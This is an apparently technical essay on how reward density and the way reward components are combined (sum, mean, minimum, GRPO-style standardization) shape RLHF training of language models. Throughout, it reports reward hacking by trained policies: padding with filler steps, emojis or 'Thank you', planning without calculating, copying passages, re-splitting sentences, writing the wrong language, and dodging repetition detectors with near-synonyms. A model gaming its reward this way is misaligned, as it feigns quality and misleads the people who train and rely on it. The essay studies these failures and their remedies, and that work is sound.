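If denser rewards make credit assignment easier, a reward on every token might work best. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared four reward densities by training Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, with PPO. They had no error labels and knew only which of two whole answers people preferred, so they trained each dense reward model to predict the preferred answer from the average of its scores within each answer.

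Their own method uses short segments that often correspond to phrases. A new segment begins wherever the starting model is very unsure which token comes next, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. Language-model judges then compared the trained policies' answers with those of a reference model:

| Text that receives one reward | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval wins, unadjusted | Arena-Hard wins | Average length on AlpacaEval |
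|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.05% | 29.07% | 31.3% | 2,164 characters |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 32.8% | 2,626 characters |
| Phrase-like segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 34.0% | 2,257 characters |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 27.2% | 1,940 characters |

Only the rewards for phrase-like segments beat the whole-answer reward on every measure. The "sentences" also ended at commas and colons, so they resemble the sub-sentences in QA-FEEDBACK more than full sentences. The policy trained with sentence rewards wrote the longest answers, and its lead on AlpacaEval disappears when win rates are adjusted for length. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 percentage points, and the sentence and token rewards are hard to distinguish from the whole-answer reward on the adjusted measure.

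Phrase-like segments also had an advantage on two other models. On Llama-3-8B, the adjusted win rate was 21.20% with whole-answer rewards, 23.84% with token rewards and 25.11% with segment rewards. Token rewards did outperform whole-answer rewards there, so the ranking of the three reward densities depends partly on the model.

Each density had its own reward model, so comparing these rows doesn't isolate the effect of density. Yin and colleagues came closer by using the segment reward model but giving the policy only the average of its scores, at the end of the answer. The adjusted win rate fell from 31.05% to 27.15%. This comparison still changes more than placement, because the dense version adds the segment rewards and the other averages them. The two totals can therefore rank a long answer and a short one differently, whereas in the toxicity experiment the totals always agreed.

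The segment method also depended heavily on how the researchers scaled the rewards. Scores tended to vary with their position in the answer, so the researchers subtracted the typical score for that position and divided by its typical spread. Without any scaling, the adjusted win rate dropped to 19.64%, well below that of the whole-answer reward. The whole-answer reward model was trained on complete answers and worked poorly on unfinished ones. When the researchers used it to score individual segments, the adjusted win rate was 14.39% and the answers shrank to 691 characters.

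In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that very fine-grained rewards can make training unstable. They trained Gemma-2-9B with a preference reward model and divided each answer's single score among its sentences. They calculated each sentence's share by replacing the sentence with alternative versions and measuring how much the score changed. The shares add up to the original score, so this method, like the sentence rewards for toxicity, aims to redistribute the reward without changing the total.

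When Chen and colleagues varied how densely rewards were placed in the text, training with sentence-level rewards at first achieved a higher reward than training with token-level ones, and moved the policy less far from its starting model. Token-level training overtook it later, but was more likely to become unstable at the start when the learning rate was high. Combining the two ended with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a preference is a noisy judgement about a whole answer, and dividing it among hundreds of tokens amplifies the noise. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) similarly suggests that in long training runs the instability of token-level rewards may outweigh their benefit.

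This objection applies less to QA-FEEDBACK, because an annotator who highlights a false sentence provides new human information about where the fault is, which dividing up a preference score does not. Noise also limits how dense the rewards can be in QA-FEEDBACK, because annotators disagreed about exactly which words to highlight, and a token-level reward would have included those disagreements.

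The effect of reward density is easier to test when the correct token is known at every position. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) trains a model to find documents by generating their identifiers, and compares token-level with whole-output rewards, using GRPO as the optimizer for both. Token-level rewards raised the share of queries with the right document in first place from 39.10% to 39.60% on one dataset and from 48.80% to 50.02% on another. The gains are small, but document identifiers are much shorter than the answers Wu and colleagues had in mind.

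In long answers, a whole-answer penalty can fall almost entirely on correct text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *BALTO* that only 2.77% of the tokens in an average answer from Qwen3-8B to financial questions were unsupported by the source documents. Yet in 94.7% of groups of eight answers, at least one answer contained such an error. Their method uses a language model to find the wrong tokens and gives each an advantage of −1. The correct factual tokens in the same answer split an equal positive total, so with three wrong tokens and sixty correct ones, each correct token gets +0.05. If the policy writes that revenue "declined by 11.4%" and only the number is wrong, the method penalizes only the number.

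Across two models and three datasets, this raised a combined measure of faithfulness and informativeness by an average of 2.7 points over the best competing training method. Some of those competing methods already used token-level feedback, so denser feedback alone cannot explain the improvement. Li and colleagues attribute it to balancing the amounts of positive and negative reward within each answer.

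In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used four recent models of up to 9 billion parameters and ASQA, the source of the QA-FEEDBACK questions. They first examined which sentences GRPO reinforces when the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Of the sentences that GRPO moved in either direction, it reinforced 75.5% of the supported ones that the models had written in their own words, 72.0% of the ones copied from the passages, and 58.8% of the empty ones, which did little more than restate the question. Because every sentence in an answer received the same advantage, whether a sentence was reinforced depended mostly on the rest of the answer.

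Their alternative scores each sentence separately and compares it with every other sentence that the policy sampled for the same question:

advantage of a sentence = (its score − mean score of all the sentences) / standard deviation

Every token in the sentence receives this advantage, and earlier sentences receive none of it. This locates errors more precisely than PPO does, but it doesn't penalize a sentence for leading the policy to make a mistake later.

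The method also gives no credit for copied or empty sentences. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the error rate in sentences the policy wrote in its own words fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences of that kind rose by a median of 46%. To see how much of this came from the sentence-level reward, Pham and colleagues also trained policies on a version that rewarded any supported sentence, copied or not. Errors in these policies' own sentences usually fell too, but in nearly every setting the policies also copied more, wrote less or wrote emptier sentences.

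## How reward density changes what can be exploited

Fine-grained RLHF adds up a reward for every segment, so the total depends on how many segments the policy writes as well as how good they are.

### What one more segment earns

Suppose a component with weight w gives +1 to a segment it passes and −1 to a segment it flags. If the policy adds a segment that passes with probability p, its expected reward changes by

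w·p − w·(1 − p) = w(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer needs the segment.

On the test set, the relevance model passed 51.3% of the sub-sentences written by the policy that Wu and colleagues trained, and the factuality model passed 81.6% of its sentences. At the published weights, the average reward is therefore about 0.01 per sub-sentence for relevance and about 0.32 per sentence for factuality. Adding another average sentence would noticeably increase the total factuality reward but barely change the relevance reward.

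The KL penalty raises the threshold because it reduces the reward when the model keeps writing after the starting model would have stopped. If the penalty is c per segment, the break-even probability becomes 0.5 + c/(2w). With w = 0.3 and c = 0.06, for example, a segment has to pass 60% of the time to break even.

The policy can exploit the sum by padding its output with segments that are much safer than its average segment. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" earns 0.8 if the relevance model accepts it as background. Even a sentence that the relevance model rejects can increase the total reward. If the passages mention it, "Gustave Eiffel also worked on the Statue of Liberty" earns +0.5 for factuality and −0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2. But the commas in "Gustave Eiffel, an engineer, also worked on the Statue of Liberty" split it into three sub-sentences, so the relevance penalty rises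 to 0.9 and the net result is −0.4.

The policy can also change where segments begin and end. "The tower opened in 1889 and its frame is wrought iron" is one sentence with no commas and gets a reward of 0.8. Dropping the "and" and splitting it into two sentences raises the total to 1.6. The incentive reverses for errors, because two false claims bring a factuality penalty of 0.5 if they share a sentence and 1.0 if they are in separate sentences. The policy can therefore increase its total reward by putting safe claims in short sentences and doubtful claims in long ones.

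Both exploits are deductions from the reward formula. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, answers on the development set became only about 5% longer during training, so the policy can't have padded them much, but splitting would barely change their length. When they removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which is consistent with the calculation. But the completeness reward also favours copying, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the sum.

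### Padding in mathematical solutions

More direct evidence comes from mathematics, where a process reward model scores each step of a solution much as the factuality model scores each sentence. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024; not the Gao who measured overoptimization) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. The reward was the sum of the solution's step scores, plus a reward if the final answer was correct.

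The steps for the process reward model were labeled by having a larger model finish each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step passes this test easily because it does nothing to stop the larger model from solving the problem. That probably explains why the process reward model gave filler high scores.

Each step scored between 0 and 1, so adding steps always raised the total, which makes padding even easier than with rewards of +1 and −1. The policy learned to write many short steps that did no mathematics. In one example, "Understand pattern" scored 0.98 and "Solve" scored 0.93. By the end of that answer, the steps were single words or an emoji, and each still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The answer received a total reward of 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 and a step at most 1, so the policy must have written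 more than 140 steps.

Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems. The policy was also rewarded for correct answers, but padding earned far more reward.

### When an added reward leaves the goal unchanged

This problem predates language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a developer can add rewards to guide learning without changing which policy is best. In a lecture on their paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a case from a bicycle simulation. The agent earned a reward for riding towards a goal but received no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

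The safe kind of added reward depends on a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. The theorem holds that a policy is optimal with this added reward exactly when it is optimal without it. The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). The added rewards then sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because everything between cancels. The theorem also requires Φ(end) to be 0 in this case, which leaves −Φ(start), and no policy can change its starting state. On the bicycle, riding away from the goal would lose whatever riding towards it had earned, so a full circle would earn nothing.

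The sentence-level toxicity reward fits the theorem if the state is the text so far and Φ is the negative of that text's toxicity score. Apart from a constant, the sentence-level reward then equals the holistic reward plus a potential-based term.

A fixed reward per segment can also be written as a change in potential, with Φ as the running total of rewards. But this Φ isn't zero at the end of the answer, so the theorem would apply only if a final penalty cancelled the whole total. In practice there is no such penalty, so ten accepted filler sentences add ten rewards to the policy's total.

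Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof assumes that the environment's transitions are "complete", and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves a similar result under weaker assumptions. The completeness assumption matters for text because a policy can only append tokens, so most states can't follow one another. The running-total calculation doesn't depend on the converse.

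The theorem is of limited use for error-type rewards because it assumes there is already a trusted reward to protect. In mathematics, the correctness of the final answer can be that reward, but Wu and colleagues' question answering task has no separate trusted reward, because the component rewards are the whole objective. Rewarding changes in a score would make the number of segments irrelevant, but the policy could still exploit any flaw in the score.

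### Clipping and differences

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clipping replaces a step's score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Good steps earn nothing and weak ones lose something, so another step can never raise the total.

The other repair, Delta, gives each step its score minus the next step's score, except for the last two steps. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. If five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, these scores give rewards of 0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.9 and 0. The rewards add up to the first step's score, 0.9, and would do so with any number of steps between the first and last. This cancellation resembles potential-based shaping, but the theorem for that method doesn't directly cover Delta, because each reward depends on a step the policy hasn't written yet.

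| Reward during training | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Plus summed step scores | 11.16% (after 1 epoch) |
| Plus standardized step scores | 29.66% (after 2 epochs), 12.36% (after 5) |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Plus differences | 30.68% |
| Plus clipped scores, then differences | 31.44% |

Rows without a note show the final model after five epochs, or passes through the training problems. Clipping and differences prevented the collapse, while standardizing the scores, which rescales them to a common mean and spread, only delayed it.

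The benefit beyond preventing damage was small. The best version beat the correct-answer reward by 0.86 points, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 5,000 problems. On five other models, the same version scored between 0.4 points lower and 0.7 points higher than the correct-answer reward, with gains on four of the five. These results suggest a real but slight improvement.

If the error-type rewards were clipped, a passed segment would get 0 and a flagged one a negative reward. Padding would no longer raise the total reward, but the safest answer would be an empty one, with a total of 0. The reward for a correct answer counteracts this in mathematics, and the completeness reward would have to do the same in question answering.

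### Taking the minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the sum in a different way. Their process reward model, trained on human labels for each solution step, gave negative scores to wrong steps, which makes their setting closer to the +1 and −1 of fine-grained RLHF. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the summed scores still collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

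One policy learned to plan without solving. When asked to compute a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use, but never put in the numbers. Planning steps scored well and a calculation might be wrong, so the policy kept the planning and dropped the calculation. Penalties for errors did not prevent this, and may have encouraged it by making calculation riskier.

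Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that the worst step determines the value of the whole solution. To do this without rewriting the training algorithm, they transformed each step's score rᵢ into

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then added the results as usual. The fraction is a weight that grows as the score falls. At their setting of T = 0.1, a step scoring −0.5 has about 22,000 times the weight of a step scoring +0.5. Almost all the reward therefore sits on the worst step. Earlier steps receive credit or blame for leading to it, and later steps receive almost none.

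With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the benchmark average reached 49.3%. Training on correct answers alone reached 48.3%, but took about three times as many training steps to match the accuracy of the methods that used step scores. These averages come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they don't reflect later training.

At training step 270, the policy trained only on the process reward model's step scores began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and every run that relied only on the process reward model ended this way. The model reads from left to right, so its score for a polite opening can't reflect whether a solution follows. A one-step answer also has only one score, so its minimum step score is easy to keep high.

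Adding a correct-answer reward on 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this collapse. The benchmark average rose to 53.3%, although nearly all of the improvement over step scores alone came from one test with 40 problems.

Their experiments also measured a policy changing how it divided its solutions into steps, which were separated by double line breaks. In one version, the training algorithm compared each step's reward with the average step reward in the other answers to the same problem. Subtracting that average once per step put solutions with more steps at a disadvantage, even when their total reward was the same. The policy stopped using double line breaks and wrote the whole solution as one step. A policy trained with Wu and colleagues' rewards could similarly change its use of commas and full stops, though it would gain by adding boundaries between safe claims.

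Some of this doesn't apply to error-type rewards. Judging a solution by its worst step makes sense for a calculation, which one wrong step usually ruins, but a wrong date doesn't make the rest of an answer false. Under a minimum, a second false sentence also adds no penalty after the first. Wu and colleagues' reward models take the whole answer as input before scoring any part of it, so they could in principle detect that an answer consists only of "Thank you". Whether they would is uncertain, because they were trained on the starting policy's answers, which probably included few like that. The factuality model might not penalize such an answer, since it contains no false claim.

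### Sum, mean, minimum and density

An example makes the ways of combining segments easier to compare. Suppose a question calls for five facts, and a factuality model always correctly scores each sentence +1 or −1. A brief answer gives only one fact, which is correct. A full answer covers all five but gets one wrong. A padded answer adds five true but unnecessary sentences to the full answer.

The last row of the table uses the reward from *ClaimDiff-RL*, which is 1 minus the number of policy errors divided by the number of differences, with all errors weighted equally. The reference answer contains the five correct facts, and every omission, contradiction and additional detail counts as a difference.

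| Combination | Brief | Full | Padded | What a policy can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1 | +3 | +8 | Adding safe sentences |
| Mean | +1 | +0.6 | +0.8 | Saying little, or diluting errors |
| Minimum | +1 | −1 | −1 | Saying little |
| 1 − error density | 0 | 0 | +0.83 | Adding harmless differences |

None of the four ranks the full answer first. The mean, for example, rewards saying little, but it can also reward padding. Adding a sentence with score x to an answer of N sentences with mean m changes the mean by (x − m)/(N + 1), so any sentence that scores above m raises it. In tests on constructed solutions, Gao and colleagues found that repeating the last sentence of a correct solution often enough made it score higher than the original, even when the score was divided by the number of steps.

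Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, use a mean in their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). A language model compares each sentence of the policy's reasoning with the evidence, giving +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward for an answer with N sentences is

R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (sum of sentence scores) / N

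A policy can't raise this reward without limit by writing more. But a wrong answer whose only reasoning is one sentence copied from the evidence gets 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a correct answer with entirely neutral reasoning (1 + 0). This follows from the formula, but in their experiments Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better reasoning.

FSPO also gives feedback within the answer. It starts from GRPO's single advantage for the whole answer, then reverses the sign for contradicted sentences if the advantage is positive and for supported sentences if it is negative. For example, in an answer with an advantage of +0.8, the tokens of a contradicted sentence get −0.8. Neutral sentences keep the answer's advantage.

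The rule therefore makes supported sentences more probable in both good and bad answers, which partly undoes the restraint that the mean imposes. It doesn't distinguish a useful supported sentence from a copied one, so it could encourage the same copying that Pham and colleagues observed.

*ClaimDiff-RL* removes some of the incentive to say little by counting omissions as errors. But its reward depends on the fraction of differences from the reference that are errors, so a model can raise its reward by adding harmless details. In the table, the full answer differs from the reference in one place, and that difference is an error, so the reward is 0. With five harmless details added, only one of six differences is an error. The effect would usually be smaller for real descriptions, which differ from their references in more places. Extra details can also belong in a long image description,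 but the formula rewards trivial ones as much as important ones.

The formula is undefined when the judge finds no differences at all. The designers give this case a neutral reward, because treating it as perfect would give high scores to short or non-committal descriptions.

They also tested a relative version of the reward that takes the reference's errors into account:

R = ½ − ½ · (E_policy − E_reference) / (W × D)

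Here E is each side's weighted error count, and W × D is its maximum possible value. If exactly one side is wrong in every difference and all errors have the same weight, the relative reward equals the version that counts only the policy's errors. The two differ when both sides are wrong, because the reference's error offsets the policy's in the relative reward. They also differ when both sides are right, because the relative reward gives half credit instead of full credit.

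In training, the relative reward kept omissions low and produced the longest descriptions. The reward that counted only the policy's errors steadily reduced false claims without a large increase in omissions. A comparison policy, trained on one overall score per description from the same judge, quickly made fewer false claims, but by writing much shorter descriptions and leaving out more facts. So dense rewards are not the source of that problem, since an overall score can also reward saying little.

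A policy can make a claim safer by making it vague, too. *ClaimDiff-RL* instructs the judge to treat hedging as an error when the image is clear, and to do the same for repetition. It then multiplies the reward by

exp(−c · max(0, n − n₀))

where n is the number of phrases such as "possibly" or "might be", n₀ is an allowance that depends on length, and c sets the strength of the penalty. A policy could still find vague wording that the phrase detector misses.

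Cheng and colleagues observed that kind of evasion with repetition. When they doubled the weight of the step scores and kept the correct-answer reward, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check. Training collapsed within five updates. When they withheld the correct-answer reward from solutions that a text-matching test flagged as repetitive, the policy repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the test could not detect, and training still collapsed.

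## How the weights divide the policy's effort

The weights influence which errors the policy learns most strongly to avoid. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and tried values from 0 to 0.5 for relevance and completeness. They chose 0.3 for both because all three rewards then rose during training. This criterion balances the reward models' scores against one another but doesn't account for how much each kind of error harms a reader.

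Fixing one weight loses little because the researchers also searched over the KL coefficient β. Multiplying all three weights and β by the same number would leave the best policy unchanged, so only their ratios matter.

### Short, medium and long answers

To see what a weight does, Wu and colleagues changed the relevance weight and kept factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3. The test-set results were:

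| Setting | Relevance weight | Average length | Sub-sentences passed for relevance | Sentences passed for factuality | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 48.99 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |
| Long | 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 48.72 |

The paper gives no unit for length, but tokens are more likely than words, because training capped answers at 200 tokens and another of the paper's policies averaged 179. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human-written answer, is the only quality score in the table that doesn't come from the reward models used in training. ROUGE scores differ by little more than a point between settings.

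The starting policy scored 51.3% for relevance, 74.9% for factuality and −0.053 for completeness. Compared with that policy, the short setting made answers less complete and the long setting made them less relevant. The medium setting improved factuality and completeness and left relevance unchanged.

Wu and colleagues also read the answers to 30 questions, and for 24 of them the answers fitted the pattern in the table. One question was when France joined the American Revolution. All three policies copied the same three sentences from the passages almost word for word, and the short policy stopped there. The medium policy added a sentence about Britain declaring war on France in 1778. The long policy added the same sentence with an extra phrase naming two treaties. That phrase contains no comma, so it didn't create another sub-sentence for the relevance model to flag.

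The percentages hide how much text of each kind the policies wrote. If segments have about the same average length in every setting, multiplying each share by the answer length gives a rough estimate:

| Setting | Text passed for relevance | Text flagged as irrelevant | Text flagged as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 48 | 27 | 18 |
| Medium | 51 | 48 | 18 |
| Long | 47 | 63 | 15 |

On this estimate, the longer answers contain hardly any more relevant text, since the relevance model flags nearly all of what they add. The amount of false text is the same in the short and medium settings, so the rise in factuality from 76.0% to 81.6% could come entirely from adding error-free sentences without removing any errors. Only the long setting seems to have reduced the amount of false text, and the reduction was small.

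### The value of one more copied sentence

The reward formula suggests why the policy adds this text when the relevance weight falls. Suppose it can add a sentence copied from the passages. The factuality model accepts the sentence, but the relevance model flags both of its sub-sentences. With a relevance weight of w, the sentence earns

0.5 − 2w

This is −0.3 in the short setting, −0.1 in the medium setting and +0.1 in the long setting. The sentence increases the total reward when w is below 0.25. Wu and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it leaves out three things that can change the result.

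The first is completeness. If the sentence raises the completeness score by x, that adds another 0.3x to the reward. In the medium setting, the sentence breaks even if the score rises by 0.33, but in the short setting the score has to rise by 1.0. This may explain why answers grew most between the short and medium settings, even though the simple calculation gives a negative reward in both.

With β at 0.3, the KL penalty cancels the gain of 0.1 in the long setting once the policy has made the sentence 1.4 times as probable as the starting model did.

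Discounting also matters, because the relevance penalties begin before the factuality reward arrives. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens with a comma after the tenth, an untrained value model predicts zero, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The first token then receives 63% of the penalty at the comma and 38% of the rewards at the full stop. In the long setting, the first token's advantage is about −0.01, although the undiscounted rewards add up to +0.1. A trained value model would remove much of this distortion.

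The weight at which a sentence switches between earning and losing reward varies by sentence. A true sentence with one relevant and one irrelevant sub-sentence earns 0.5 at every weight, and one with three irrelevant sub-sentences loses reward in all three settings. Changing the weight therefore mainly affects sentences whose total reward is close to zero.

### Relevance and completeness during training

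The conflict between components also appears over the course of training. Wu and colleagues plotted each reward on the development set as the medium policy trained. Factuality rose throughout. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then recovered. All three levelled off later in training.

The researchers explain this by comparing relevance to precision, the share of the answer that belongs there, and completeness to recall, the share of the needed information that the answer includes. Cutting background improves relevance but can reduce completeness. The policy may have first learned to cut background, which would explain the early rise in relevance, and later learned to copy because copying raised factuality and completeness, which would explain the fall. The researchers standardized each curve before plotting it, so the plot shows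 when each reward changed but not by how much.

### Why a weight of 0.3 can count for more than 0.5

A policy learns from differences between rewards, so a component's effective weight depends on its nominal weight (the coefficient on its reward), how many segments it scores, and how much its scores vary.

The labels used to train the relevance model covered about 5.4 sub-sentences per answer. At a weight of 0.3, the difference in reward between passing all of them and failing all of them is 3.2. For factuality, the same difference is at most 3.0 in an answer with three sentences, even though the weight is higher, at 0.5.

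Rewards rarely reach these extremes, so the standard deviation is a better guide. If each segment passes or fails independently, a component with n segments, pass rate p and weight w has a standard deviation of

2w · √(n·p·(1 − p))

The relevance component has a standard deviation of about 0.70, given 5.4 sub-sentences and the starting policy's pass rate. The factuality component, with three sentences, has a standard deviation of about 0.75, so the two have nearly equal influence. If the policy improved until 95% of its sentences passed for factuality, that component's standard deviation would halve to 0.38, and relevance would dominate even with the weights unchanged. These figures are only illustrative because segments in real answers are not independent.

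Completeness has the same nominal weight as relevance, but equal weights don't guarantee equal influence because the scores are on different scales. The average completeness scores of the short and long policies differ by 0.47, or 0.14 after weighting. Changing a single sub-sentence from irrelevant to relevant adds 0.6 to the weighted reward in the medium setting. Wu and colleagues don't report how much completeness scores vary among answers to the same question, so the effective weight of completeness is unknown.

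*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in image generation. It combines a learned preference score with a checklist reward of 0 or 1, and reports that the weight between them is extremely hard to tune because their spreads differ.

### How GRPO favours the component that varies most

GRPO standardizes the total reward within each group, which does nothing to balance the components inside it. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the consequence. For a very large group of answers, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

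(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. If two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy gets almost no signal from the smaller one.

This gets worse when the same two components conflict. If their correlation with each other is −0.5, the smaller one's correlation with the advantage is −0.33, so GRPO tends to reinforce answers that score worse on it. This could happen with relevance and completeness if one varied much more than the other.

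MO-GRPO fixes this by standardizing each component separately within the group and then adding the results. In the example with conflict, both components then have a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The policy raised its readability score partly by writing English, which the Japanese readability measure scored highly. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, whose judgements were not part of the reward, preferred the MO-GRPO policy to the starting model 68.8% of the time, but preferred the GRPO policy to the starting model only 35.6% of the time.

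In translation into Chinese, 14.7% of the starting model's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, and MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. When the researchers added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the rate fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. Balancing the components limited the damage from a flawed readability reward, and fixing that reward removed most of the problem.

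Another test suggests that the rewards don't have to be standardized separately for each prompt. The researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance and kept them fixed. This also prevented the exploitation, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. Fixed estimates are less reliable when the training text changes, because the spread of the rewards changes too.

Giving rewards equal influence doesn't resolve a real conflict between them. In a third experiment, one reward model tended to score longer answers higher, while a second reward was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first at the expense of the second, while MO-GRPO barely changed either. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right result because both rewards mattered, but a developer might equally conclude that the policy had learned very little.

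### When different rewards produce the same advantage

Adding the components before standardizing them also discards information when they have the same spread. Suppose two reward models, one for factuality and one for completeness, each give every answer to the Eiffel Tower question a 1 or 0, and the policy writes two answers, A and B. The advantages below use equal weights.

| Factuality and completeness of A | Factuality and completeness of B | Add, then standardize (A, B) | Standardize, then add (A, B) |
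|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first row, B is better on one component. In the second, it is better on both, but GRPO gives it the same advantage because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose standardizing first, which distinguishes the two cases. For each component k, their method computes

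Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

and adds the results with their weights:

A = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ

It then subtracts the mean of A over the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add components. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge. Apart from the weights and the batch step, the formula is the same as MO-GRPO's.

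The last row of the table shows a limit of both methods, which give the same advantage to a true but incomplete answer and a complete but false one. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which one component's rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and the other's are 0, 0 and 1. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here, which is true of each component by itself, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel. When two components always add up to the same total, someone still has to decide which matters more.

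With more components, the cancellation is not automatic. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding the rewards before standardizing gives many different combinations of rewards the same advantage, and that standardizing each reward first can generally give different advantages to answers with equal totals.

A simpler repair is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the first two rows would then be ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this when training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format:

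| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

These are averages over five training runs. Without the division, the policy never learned the format, possibly in part because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

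In mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of no more than 4,000 tokens. They compared GDPO with GRPO on three models and five benchmarks, and training with GDPO led to fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy was higher with GDPO in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The largest gain in accuracy over GRPO was on the AIME competition problems, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so it kept almost all of its accuracy with GDPO while its answers became much shorter, but it lost accuracy with GRPO.

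The programming experiments added a third reward for code that runs without errors. Code from the two methods' policies passed similar shares of the tests, but GDPO's policies wrote fewer overlong answers and less code that crashed.

*Two is better than one* (2026) isolates more carefully the effect of standardizing each reward before adding them or adding them first. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B once each way with the same prompts, optimizer and random seeds, and both versions produced advantages with a standard deviation of about 1. Accuracy held its peak when they standardized each reward first, but peaked early and then drifted down when they added the rewards first.

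### The costs of equal influence

Standardizing a component enlarges rare differences. If the factuality model flags one answer in a group of eight, that answer's standardized factuality reward is −2.47. If it flags four, each gets only −0.94. A stronger penalty for a rare error may be useful, but as real errors become rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms, and standardization gives a lone flag the largest penalty.

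Negative correlation between components can also amplify noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that when one reward tends to rise as another falls, their sum varies little, so GRPO divides by a small number and turns minor differences into large advantages. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, the sum has a standard deviation of only 0.45, and dividing by it more than doubles every difference. GDPO only partly removes this problem, although the paper credits it with doing so fully, because its batch step also divides by the standard deviation of a sum. If the components conflict on most prompts, that standard deviation is small too, and the amplification returns across the batch. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correlation-based normalization that can replace the batch step, but claims only that it is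 compatible with GDPO, not that it always improves on it.

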